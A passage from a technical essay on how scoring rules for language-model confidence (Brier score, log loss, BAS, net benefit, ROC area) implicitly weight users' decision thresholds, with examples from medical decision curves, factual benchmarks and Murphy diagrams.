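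Suppose equal numbers of quiz players and pharmacists use a model. The players have a threshold of 0.5 and a stake of 2, and the pharmacists have a threshold of 0.99 and a stake of 100. If everyone asks one question a day, the pharmacists' threshold should get 50 times the weight. If each player asks 50 questions for every one that a pharmacist asks, the two thresholds should get equal weight.

Researchers usually set the stake by convention. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) sets it to 2, so that when both errors are equally bad, each counts as 1 and the loss is on the same scale as the error rate. An even weight over t then gives the Brier score. This convention is sensible for comparing metrics, but it becomes an empirical claim once someone reads the score as the average benefit to users.

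The table shows what happens when an evaluator averages evenly over t while holding different quantities fixed.

| Quantity held fixed | Gain from acting rightly | Loss from acting wrongly | Stake | Loss after an even average over t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | t/(1 − t) | 1/(1 − t) | the asymmetric rule behind BAS |
| Loss | (1 − t)/t | 1 | 1/t | its mirror image |
| Sum of the two | 1 − t | t | 1 | half the Brier score |

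The mirror image gives a penalty of q for a wrong answer and −ln q − (1 − q) for a right one. The penalty for an overconfident error is therefore at most 1, while the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as q approaches 0. Adding the weightings in the first two rows gives 1/t + 1/(1 − t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is the weighting for log loss.

You can't tell from a score's weighting how much of it comes from the spread of thresholds and how much from the stakes. BAS suits a population with evenly spread thresholds and stakes that grow as 1/(1 − t), but it equally suits one with identical stakes and most thresholds close to 1.

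### The share of weight above 0.99

The medication example had a threshold of 0.99, so the share of a score's weight above 0.99 is a useful measure of how much the score counts such decisions. The total weight is infinite for BAS near a threshold of 1, and for log loss near both 0 and 1, so calculating the share requires limits on confidence. If confidence must stay between 0.0001 and 0.9999, the total weight for BAS is ln(0.9999/0.0001) = 9.21, and half of it, ln(0.01/0.0001) = 4.61, lies above 0.99. Log loss has almost the same weight above 0.99, 4.62, but its total is 18.42 because it has as much weight near 0 as near 1, so its share is a quarter. For the Brier score, the share is 0.0099/0.9998, or about 1%.

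| Limits on stated confidence | Brier score | Log loss | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.9% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.0001 to 0.9999 | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.000001 to 0.999999 | 1% | 33% | 67% |

Wu and colleagues cap confidence for numerical stability, but the cap also changes how much weight BAS gives to high thresholds. Raising it from 0.999 to 0.999999 doubles the share of BAS that concerns thresholds above 0.99. Anyone who publishes a BAS result should therefore state the cap.

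This weight affects a model's score only if the model outputs confidences that high. If its confidence is never above 0.98, users with thresholds over 0.99 always abstain and contribute nothing to its BAS.

Wu and colleagues also describe versions of BAS for riskier uses, in which the density of thresholds is 2t or 3t² instead of even. Their weighting is the chosen density divided by 1 − t. With the cap at 0.9999, the two versions raise the share of weight on thresholds above 0.99 from 50% to 56% and 59%. With a constant stake, the even, 2t and 3t² densities would put 1%, 2% and 3% of the weight there. The unit of utility, which the paper doesn't discuss as a choice, therefore affects this share far more than the choice of risk profile does.

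### Whether BAS differs in structure from proper scoring rules

Wu and colleagues prove that BAS is proper, but say it "differs structurally" from log loss because log loss treats overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically. BAS is the only metric in their comparison that penalizes overconfidence asymmetrically, and the only one derived from decision theory.

BAS penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. In one of their examples, two models each answer one question correctly and one incorrectly. Model A states a confidence of 0.999 for both answers, and model B states 0.001. They have the same log loss (3.45) and the same Brier score (0.50), but A's BAS is −2.45 and B's is 0.0005. Someone who relied on A would act on a wrong answer at almost any threshold, while someone who relied on B would nearly always abstain.

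Both models have the same accuracy, so the whole difference comes from the weighting. Replacing 1/(1 − t) with its mirror image 1/t makes A beat B by the same 2.45 points. Log loss adds the two weightings, so the models tie under it. Asymmetry is thus a property of the weighting, and any proper score can be given an asymmetric weighting. Brümmer and Doddington had published the rule behind BAS in 2013.

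The other claim is wrong because log loss and the Brier score are also averages of decision losses over thresholds, as Schervish showed in 1989. Both fit the weighted version of BAS that Wu and colleagues define. If the density of thresholds is 2(1 − t), the factor 1 − t cancels with the stake, and the result is accuracy minus the Brier score, the same reward that the other group derived. Log loss needs a density proportional to 1/t, which has an infinite total unless t has a lower limit above zero.

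BAS has a useful zero point. A model that always abstains scores 0, so a negative BAS means that users, on this average, would do better to ignore the model. Accuracy minus the Brier score has the same zero point but weights the thresholds differently, so a model can be worth using by one measure and not by the other. For example, a model that states 0.99 for every answer and is right 75% of the time scores about −0.16 on BAS and 0.50 on accuracy minus the Brier score.

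### Even over t or even over log-odds

Even with a fixed unit of utility, thresholds can be spread evenly over t or over log-odds, the logarithm of the cost ratio. The two spreads differ because a small step dt in the threshold is a step of dt/(t(1 − t)) in log-odds. With a constant stake, an even spread over t therefore gives the Brier score, while an even spread over log-odds gives log loss.

People describe the same weighting very differently depending on which scale they use. Flores and colleagues present log loss as a uniform average over log-odds. Wu, Liu and colleagues derive a version of log loss, cut off near 0 and 1, from the same density, but describe that density as emphasising the two extremes. Both descriptions are correct, because a density that is uniform over log-odds puts more weight near 0 and 1 on the probability scale.

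There is a similar disagreement about the Brier score. Hand objects to its even weight over t because it treats extreme costs as just as likely as moderate ones. He recommends a density proportional to t(1 − t), which puts only 0.03% of its weight above 0.99. Flores and colleagues point out that on the log-odds scale the Brier score already concentrates its weight near equal costs. Half of the weight lies at cost ratios between 1/3 and 3.

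Experts may be more comfortable with one scale than another. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, suggest that in some settings an expert can more easily say how many times worse one error is than the other. A single ratio converts directly to a threshold, but the midpoint of a range depends on the scale. Suppose a doctor says that a wrong answer is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a right one is good. The midpoint of the ratios is 54, which gives a threshold of 0.98. The corresponding thresholds are 0.9 and 0.99, and their midpoint is 0.945, a ratio of about 17. The midpoint on the log-odds scale is a ratio of about 30, or a threshold of 0.97.

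An even spread doesn't express ignorance either. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance*, call an even spread over the ranks of a classifier's scores a strong assumption that people make without noticing. The same holds for an even spread over the threshold t, which makes a cost ratio between 1 and 3 about 28 times as likely as one between 99 and 999. An even spread over log-odds makes the second range about twice as likely as the first.

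Combining the two choices gives four weightings, and an evaluator could describe each as counting all thresholds equally. The table shows the share of weight each puts on thresholds above 0.99, with confidence again limited to between 0.0001 and 0.9999.

| Spread of thresholds | Stake constant | Gain from a right answer constant |
|---|---|---|
| Even over t | Brier score, 1% | BAS, 50% |
| Even over log-odds | log loss, 25% | weighting 1/(t(1 − t)²), 99% |

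### The same dispute in medicine

Medical statisticians have argued over the same question for longer. They often judge a model that predicts disease by its net benefit, which at threshold t is

(true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients.

If doctors biopsy everyone whose risk exceeds 20%, and among 1,000 patients they find 100 cancers and do 200 unnecessary biopsies, the net benefit is (100 − 200 × 0.25)/1,000 = 0.05. That is as good as finding 50 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit against the threshold.

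Net benefit uses the payoffs of Kalai and colleagues' prompt, with a sick patient in place of a right answer and treatment in place of acting. Flores and colleagues show that it equals the share of patients who have the disease minus the average threshold loss divided by 1 − t. An even average of net benefit over all thresholds is therefore BAS. Flores and colleagues' printed formula for this average mistakenly uses the predicted risk as the loss for patients with the disease. The loss should be 1 minus the predicted risk.

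The dispute began in 2017, when Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation, in which a highly sensitive test had a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold than a highly specific test (0.17 against 0.10), although the specific test had the better Brier score (0.14 against 0.41, where lower is better). One response is to average only over plausible thresholds, but that doesn't settle which quantity to average.

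Flores and colleagues argue against averaging net benefit. Their argument depends on which cost stays fixed as the threshold varies. Patients with prostate cancer may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Suppose an untreated cancer costs every patient 1. A patient who puts the burden of treatment at 0.1 has a threshold of 0.1 and gains 0.9 from a treatment he needs. A patient who puts it at 0.5 has a threshold of 0.5 and gains 0.5. The stake, which is the burden plus the gain, is 1 for both, so an even average over their thresholds gives the Brier weighting.

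Net benefit instead sets the gain from a needed treatment to 1 for both patients, which implies that the harm of an untreated cancer is 1.11 for the first patient and 2 for the second. An average of net benefit would count the second man's survival 1.8 times as much as the first man's, only because he minds the side effects more. This is a good reason not to average net benefit here. Flores and colleagues show that rescaling the horizontal axis of the decision curve fixes the problem, since the right scale turns the area between the curve and its maximum into a Brier score or log loss.

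The choice of unit makes little practical difference in much of medicine, where thresholds often lie between 5% and 20%. Over that range, the factor 1/(1 − t) rises only from 1.05 to 1.25. Between 90% and 99%, where many serious uses of language models lie, it rises from 10 to 100. The factor also depends on how the event is worded. For the hazard warning, it is 1.02 if the event is "there is a hazard" and 50 if the event is "there is no hazard". This rewording changes an average of net benefit but not the Brier score or log loss.

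Flores and colleagues state two assumptions behind their argument. The loss from treatment must be the same whether or not the patient has the disease, and the loss from a missed case must be the same at every threshold. The second assumption often fails for language models. Suppose a user can either rely on the model or pay an expert who is always right. If the expert charges $50 for any question, the threshold is 0.5 when an error would cost $100 and 0.99 when it would cost $5,000. A right answer from the model saves the user $50 in both cases, so the stakes are $100 and $5,000, and the factor of fifty in BAS is correct. If every error costs $5,000 and the experts' fees vary, the stake is constant and the Brier score has the correct factor. In practice both probably vary, and experts tend to charge more for questions where mistakes are expensive. An evaluator who wants the score to represent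 users' losses must therefore estimate the stake at each threshold as well as how common each threshold is.

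## The weightings that current evaluations already use

Few evaluators write down a weighting, but anyone can work it out from how a score treats right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If these earn R, W and A, a right answer gains R − A over abstaining and a wrong one loses A − W, so the score puts all its weight on the threshold

t = (A − W)/(R − W).

Scores calculated from the stated confidence itself take a little more work. The table covers both kinds.

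| Score | How evaluators calculate it | Thresholds that count |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on open questions | 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one or an abstention | 0 |
| Classification accuracy | share of cases on the correct side of one half | ½ |
| Net score | 1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for abstaining | ½ |
| Net score with a penalty of 4 | 1 for right, −4 for wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.8 |
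| Hallucination rate | wrong answers divided by everything except right answers | above 1, so no answer is worth giving |
| Brier score | mean squared error of the confidence | all, evenly |
| BAS | average answer-or-abstain payoff | all, in proportion to 1/(1 − t) |
| Expected calibration error | average gap between confidence and accuracy, in bins | those next to the model's own confidences |
| Risk-coverage area | error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over how many to keep | none fixed, because only ranks matter |
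| ROC area | chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | the model's own confidences, if it is calibrated |

### Accuracy and free guessing

Most language-model benchmarks report accuracy, which gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score of 0. The decision threshold is therefore 0, so a model should answer even when it has a 1% chance of being right.

Classification accuracy, by contrast, puts its weight at ½. A spam filter must choose one of two labels, and either choice can be a mistake. Both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount, which implies a threshold of ½. This textbook result puts the weight in the wrong place for chatbots, which can abstain.

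Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there guessing may score better. WildBench uses language models to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, and a poor reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, as "I don't know" probably would. If a good reply scores 8, a flawed one 5 and an abstention 4, the formula gives t = (4 − 5)/(8 − 5) = −⅓. A negative threshold means that even a reply certain to contain errors scores higher than abstaining.

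Free guessing is sensible for some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, argues that attempts which might fail are useful when a model writes new software features, but that models should never make up facts. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, so a bad attempt does little harm. A user who asks for a fact usually has no such test.

### Net scores and their penalties

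The company's own factual benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, which models answer without tools. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention or partly correct answer 0, which puts the threshold at ½.

They took the general formula from earlier work, which left the size of the penalty open, and set the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one. They argue that the index reflects how useful a model is in practice, but this holds only for users who lose as much from an error as they gain from a right answer. Equal weighting also fits poorly with the view that models should never make up facts, which would imply a threshold close to 1. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong, which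 a model could reasonably take to mean a threshold of 60% or 95%.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth out of 36 models. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored a net 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. A year later the leader scored 54, even though the company had removed the questions that had become too easy.

The leaderboard also reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Accuracy has a threshold of 0. The hallucination rate is at the opposite extreme, because answering never lowers it, however sure the model is. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then answers ten of those 40 and gets all ten right, its rate rises to 10/40, or 25%. A program that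 always abstains has a perfect rate of 0.

A different model leads each of the three columns of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from autumn 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate at 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, and its figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it isn't in the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

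In September 2026, the net score was also one of ten components of the headline index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models for general ability. Humanity's Last Exam was another, so the index averaged tests with different cost ratios.

Anthropic also uses a net score in the system cards it publishes with its models. Kalai and colleagues were referring to the Claude Opus 4.6 card when they objected to fixing the threshold at ½ for everyone, though they consider a net score arguably better than accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If this score uses the same payoffs, slightly under half of the extra answers were right. Someone who judges by accuracy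 would then consider the newer model better, while someone who considers an error three times as bad as a right answer is good would consider it clearly worse.

Researchers use the same payoffs under other names. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which studies when models that read text in images should abstain, calls them "effective reliability". It also reports "abstention accuracy", the share of cases in which the model either answered correctly or abstained when it would have been wrong. Under this score, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 1 − p, so the threshold is again ½. The two scores have the same weighting, but abstention accuracy is higher by the share of questions on which the model's answer is or would have been wrong, which does not depend on when the model abstains. A model that would get every question wrong and always abstains therefore gets a perfect abstention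 accuracy and an effective reliability of 0.

A few evaluators choose a stiffer penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering and subtracts 4 points per error, which puts the threshold at 0.8. It justifies this as the behavior one would want from a company's knowledge-base assistant. Most benchmarks don't tie their penalty to a specific use in this way, but the choice is still a judgment, not based on measured losses or, as in UtilityBench, on ratings of the harm each error would do. The products aren't told about the penalty, because the test is meant to measure how readily they abstain as sold.

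### Stating the penalty in the question

If the question doesn't state the penalty, a low score may result from either poor judgment or a wrong guess about the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the rule in the question, such as 75% credit for abstaining. They first made the proposal in a September 2025 preprint and published a fuller version in *Nature* in April 2026.

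They tested the idea on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9). With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved the models' scores, as the table shows for the two lower thresholds.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, rule unstated | Net score, rule stated |
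|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude's accuracy rose by nine points when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty, so ordinary accuracy had understated how many questions it could answer correctly. The same happened with GPT-5-mini. When the rule was unstated, it abstained on 63% of the questions and got 16% right, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When told to guess, it abstained on fewer than 2% and got 22% right, compared with 20% for o4-mini.

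The main experiment examined developers' incentives. Kalai and colleagues gave each model a simple safeguard against made-up answers, which had it answer twice and abstain if the two replies disagreed. Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, by ten points for Gemini and thirteen for Grok, so a developer who competes on accuracy would leave it out. When the rule was stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. It could help even at a penalty of zero because there it picked the better of the two replies instead of abstaining.

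Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of open rubrics, which is that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that follows a stated rule well may still misjudge, in ordinary conversation, which questions need more care. Testing this requires someone to set a hidden penalty suited to each question.

Open rubrics don't remove the need for a weighting either. The paper reports each threshold separately, but a leaderboard with a single score has to combine them. Suppose it takes a plain average of the four scores, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. The stakes at the four thresholds are then 1, 2, 4 and 10, so the 0.9 threshold gets 59% of the weight. If abstaining instead earns t and errors earn 0, the stakes are equal and each threshold gets 25%. Neither average covers the medication example, because none of the four thresholds is above 0.9.

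### The even weighting of ConfidenceBench

Some newer tests ask for a probability and use the Brier score, which gives every threshold the same weight. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. If it refuses, the evaluators pick a random option and record a confidence of 25%.

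Guessing at random with 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367 because it often assigned very high confidence to wrong answers about puzzles and books. On the unknowable questions, many of the stronger models gave 25% confidence but were right more often than that.

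The July 2026 paper motivates the test with serious errors in medicine and software. It uses the Brier score because the score rewards honest probabilities and, unlike calibration error, doesn't depend on how the evaluator groups the answers. Both are good reasons to use a proper score, but log loss and BAS have the same two properties. Neither reason explains why users with a threshold of 0.1 should count as much as users with a threshold of 0.9, or why only 1% of the weight should lie above 0.99. An even weighting may be fair for a general test, but it gives limited information about the serious errors that motivate this one.

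### Calibration error and risk-coverage area

To calculate the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. Suppose a model states confidence q for a group of answers, but only a smaller share p is right. A user whose threshold t is between p and q acts on these answers and loses t − p per answer compared with abstaining. This loss is largest, at almost q − p, when t is just below q. The gap in each bin is therefore the loss of the user whom the misstatement hurts most. Because that user's threshold is close to the stated confidence, a model that states 0.7 and one that states 0.95 are evaluated for users with different thresholds.

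The rate at which the penalty grows leads to the same conclusion. Calibration error grows in proportion to the gap between q and p, while ½ω(p)(q − p)² grows with the square of that gap, and no finite ω(p) can remove this difference.

Binning can also hide calibration errors. Suppose half of a model's answers have a stated confidence of 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, and the other half have a stated confidence of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the measured error is 0. With twenty equal bins, the error is 0.08. A user with a threshold of 0.95 would act only on the answers that are right 91% of the time, and not on those that are right 99% of the time.

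Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and in mid-2025 the calibration error was above 70% for most models. Kalai and colleagues object to treating this as a measure of hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right. Calibration error helps a developer find out whether a model is overconfident, but it doesn't measure how much harm the overconfidence does.

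Researchers who study abstention often use the area under the risk-coverage curve. They rank answers by confidence, keep the top share c, record the error rate among those, and average this rate over all c from 0 to 1. A wrong answer whose rank is a fraction u from the top counts toward the error rate for every c above u, so its weight is the integral of 1/c from u to 1, which is −ln u. An error 1% from the top has a weight of 4.6, one in the middle has 0.69, and one in last place has 0.

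These penalties depend only on rank. Suppose two models give the same answers and rank them in the same order, but the first model's confidences run from 0.99 down to 0.90 and the second's from 0.60 down to 0.51. The two areas are identical, yet a user with a threshold of 0.8 would act on every answer from the first model and on none from the second.

*Reading Between the Lines* also reports accuracy among the answered questions. The threshold set by this metric depends on the model in a simpler way, because one more answer raises the accuracy only if its chance of being right exceeds the current accuracy. The threshold is therefore 0.9 for a model that is right on 90% of the questions it answers and 0.6 for one that is right on 60%.

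### Hand's result on the ROC area

The ROC area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information, and 1 means perfect separation. Hand showed in 2009 that using the ROC area to measure decisions amounts to making a different assumption for each model about how bad each kind of error is. Many researchers like the measure because it seems to require no such assumption.

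The derivation is short if the model is calibrated. Let f(t) be the density of its stated confidences and π the share of its answers that are right. Among answers with confidence t, a share t is right, so t·f(t) is the density of right answers at that confidence and (1 − t)·f(t) the density of wrong ones. A user with threshold t has the average loss

R(t) = t × (share of answers that are wrong with confidence above t) + (1 − t) × (share that are right with confidence up to t).

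Now multiply by f(t) and integrate. The first term pairs each right answer with all the wrong answers above it, and the second pairs each wrong answer with all the right answers below it. Both therefore count the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and

∫ R(t) f(t) dt = 2π(1 − π)(1 − ROC area).

The ROC area is an average of threshold losses, weighted by f, the model's own distribution of confidence. If a calibrated model spreads its confidence evenly from 0 to 1, the ROC area weights all thresholds equally, as the Brier score does. If the model's confidences all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the average includes only the losses of users whose thresholds are in that range.

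For example, two calibrated models, A and B, could each be right half of the time. A states a confidence of 0.8 for half of its answers and 0.2 for the rest. B states 1 for 30% of its answers, all of which are right, and about 0.29 for the rest. Both have an ROC area of 0.80, but calculating that area uses thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 for A, and about 0.29 and 1 for B. A pharmacist with a threshold of 0.99 could act on 30% of B's answers and none of A's.

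Hand compares letting the weighting depend on the model to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on the person's height. He argues that how bad one error is relative to another depends on the problem, not the model. Hand and Anagnostopoulos credit Hilden with a similar criticism in 1991. Hand's remedy, the H measure, applies one weighting to every model. He prefers that researchers choose the weighting for each problem, with a standard default for comparison.

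To handle rare events such as fraud, Hand and Anagnostopoulos have since recommended a different default, a Beta distribution that peaks at π. Fraud detectors tested on the same transactions share the same π. But when the event is "this model's answer is right", π is the model's accuracy, so the default would peak at 0.3 for a model that is right 30% of the time and at 0.8 for one that is right 80% of the time. It would then weight thresholds differently for the two models, which is the problem the H measure was meant to solve. An evaluator of language models therefore has to fix one peak for all of them.

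The main reply came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept Hand's algebra but reject as too optimistic his assumption that users always set the best cut-off for their costs. If cost ratios are instead spread evenly over t, and each user's cut-off is the confidence of a randomly chosen case, then the expected loss falls linearly as the ROC area rises, and the spread of costs is the same for every model.

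The mathematics is right, but this user ignores how bad each kind of error is for her when she chooses the cut-off. If right and wrong answers are equally common, her expected loss is ¼ even when the model separates them perfectly, on a scale where an average error counts as a loss of 1. She acts like someone who has no idea how bad her errors are. A pharmacist who knows that her threshold is 0.99 would do much better by using it.

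A later reply describes a more natural use for the ROC area. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) match each common metric to a way of setting cut-offs, and advise evaluators to pick the metric that fits what users will know. In a talk announced by UCL ELLIS (2014), Flach described a "rehabilitation" of the ROC area for users who set the cut-off by the share of cases they want to act on, as a clinic with a fixed number of review slots would.

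*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) objects that the distribution of costs in Hand's remedy is arbitrary, and reports that defenders of the ROC area dislike having to guess at one. But the ROC area avoids the guess only by using a weighting that nobody chose. Any default is somewhat arbitrary, but readers can at least challenge one that is stated.

Both sides agree that the ROC area is a sound measure of separation, but it does not measure calibration. A model with a perfect ROC area can therefore still mislead anyone who reads its confidence as the probability that it is correct.

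### What researchers report in practice

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability), and CHIL (health). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check whether each paper involved a yes-or-no classifier and to list the metrics it reported. They then used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to recheck the papers with such classifiers, and checked a few by hand.

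| Metric | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| ROC area | less common than accuracy | less common than accuracy | 78.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Proper scores such as the Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of the papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML. Most papers therefore either put all the weight on a threshold of ½ or weight thresholds according to each model's own confidence. Flores and colleagues consider this a mismatch, because most real uses involve separate decisions by people whose thresholds are uncertain, and proper scores suit that case.

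The counts for accuracy and ROC area are probably reliable, since they held up in both the recheck and the hand checks. The claim about real uses is weaker. Separate decisions were far more common than a fixed quota in the second model's results, but the researchers left this out of their summary figures because it required more complex reasoning. The survey also covers classifiers in general and predates the confidence benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, so it shows the habits that researchers brought to language models rather than how they evaluate those models today.

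## How model rankings change with the weighting

Two evaluators can weight the thresholds very differently and still agree on which model is better. They will always agree if one model has the lower threshold loss at every t. If each model is better at some thresholds, the ranking depends on the weighting.

### Murphy diagrams and dominance

A chart shows which case applies. For every threshold t from 0 to 1, the evaluator calculates the average loss of a user who acts whenever the stated confidence exceeds t, then plots loss against t, with one curve per model. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) named this chart a Murphy diagram after Allan Murphy, whose 1966 work linked forecast scores to cost-loss ratios. The area under a curve is half the model's Brier score, and its height at t = ½ is half the error rate. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the loss so that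 the area equals the Brier score and the height at t = ½ equals the error rate.

The model that is right on 28% of questions and always states 28% has the simplest curve. Users with thresholds below 0.28 act on every answer, and 72% of the answers are wrong, so their loss is 0.72t. Users with higher thresholds abstain and miss the right answers, so their loss is 0.28(1 − t). The curve therefore rises to 0.20 at t = 0.28 and then falls. Anyone who knows the model's accuracy can do this well without confidence estimates. If another model with the same accuracy has a higher loss at some threshold, users with that threshold would do better to ignore its confidence.

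One model dominates another if its curve is never above the other's. Every proper score is a sum of threshold losses with weights of zero or more, so the dominant model does at least as well on all of them. The evaluator can therefore compare the two curves instead of checking infinitely many scores. Each curve is a straight line between neighbouring confidence values, so the evaluator only has to compare the curves just before and just after each value that either model states. Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct values in the sentiment test, so it adds few points to check.

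If the curves cross, neither model dominates. An evaluator can rank either model first by putting enough weight on the thresholds where it is better, and the score stays strictly proper if every other threshold keeps a little weight. The ranking is still fixed over any range of thresholds where the curves don't cross. For example, if they cross only at 0.3, every weighting confined to thresholds above 0.3 gives the same order.

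The diagram assumes that both models are scored on the same outcomes. For language models that write their own answers, the evaluator can instead plot average utility, (1 − t)y − L_t. One model then dominates another if its curve is higher at every threshold.

### Why curves cross

For some pairs of models, changing the weighting can't reverse the ranking. A forecast is ideal if it states the true probability given everything the forecaster knows. As Ehm and colleagues recount, Holzmann and Eulert proved in 2014 that an ideal forecaster who knows everything an ideal rival knows, and possibly more, dominates the rival, meaning she does at least as well at every threshold. She could always ignore the extra information and copy the rival's decisions, so having it can't make her worse off.

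The ranking of two models can depend on the weighting when each has information that the other lacks. For example, suppose the two calibrated models from the discussion of the ROC area, C and D, forecast the same events, half of which happen. C assigns a probability of 0.8 to half of the events and 0.2 to the rest. D assigns a probability of 1 to 30% of the events, all of which happen, and about 0.29 to the rest.

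| Threshold | Loss for C | Loss for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

C is better for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, and D is better from 0.5 up to 1. D has the lower Brier score (0.143 versus 0.160) and log loss (0.42 versus 0.50). But C has the lower average loss (0.10 versus 0.12) when thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 are weighted equally and all others get zero weight. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so better calibration can't make these rankings agree. The rankings differ because D can pick out sure cases, while C is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

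Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that for two calibrated forecasts, the Murphy curves cross exactly as often as the ROC curves do. An evaluator can therefore tell from the ROC curves of calibrated models whether their ranking depends on the weighting. This doesn't work for uncalibrated models, because exaggerating all of a model's probabilities doesn't change its ROC curve.

Miscalibration is the other common cause. Whether it makes the ranking depend on the weighting is partly determined by the direction of the errors. Suppose the true probability is 0.90, and one model gives 0.80 while another gives 0.85. Users with thresholds between 0.85 and 0.90 make the wrong decision with either model. Users with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.85 make the wrong decision only with the model that gives 0.80. The estimate closer to the true probability is therefore at least as good for every user, and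 this holds for any two estimates that are both too low or both too high.

Forecasts above and below the true probability mislead different users, so choosing a weighting means deciding which error is worse. In *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, Machete (2012) compared how common scores rate two forecasts that miss by the same amount. The Brier score rates them equally, log loss favors the one closer to one half, and the spherical score favors the more confident one. For a true probability of 0.90, the table shows the expected penalty under each of these scores and BAS, compared with stating 0.90.

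| Score | Stating 0.85 | Stating 0.94 | Stating 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Log loss | 0.0109 | 0.0119 | 0.0207 |
| BAS | 0.0095 | 0.0111 | 0.0193 |
| Spherical score | 0.0019 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |

The weightings explain this pattern. Log loss and BAS put more weight just above 0.90 than just below it, so they penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. They even score 0.85 better than 0.94, though 0.94 is closer to the true value. The spherical score has the weighting (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2), which is 2.8 at one half and falls to 1 at either end, so it penalizes a report more for erring towards one half.

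The ranking can also depend on the weighting when one forecaster is calibrated but less informed and the other is better informed but miscalibrated. One example in Ehm and colleagues compares a forecaster who knows only the long-run average with one who knows today's conditions but adds random noise to the forecast. Their curves cross, so which forecast is better depends on the user.

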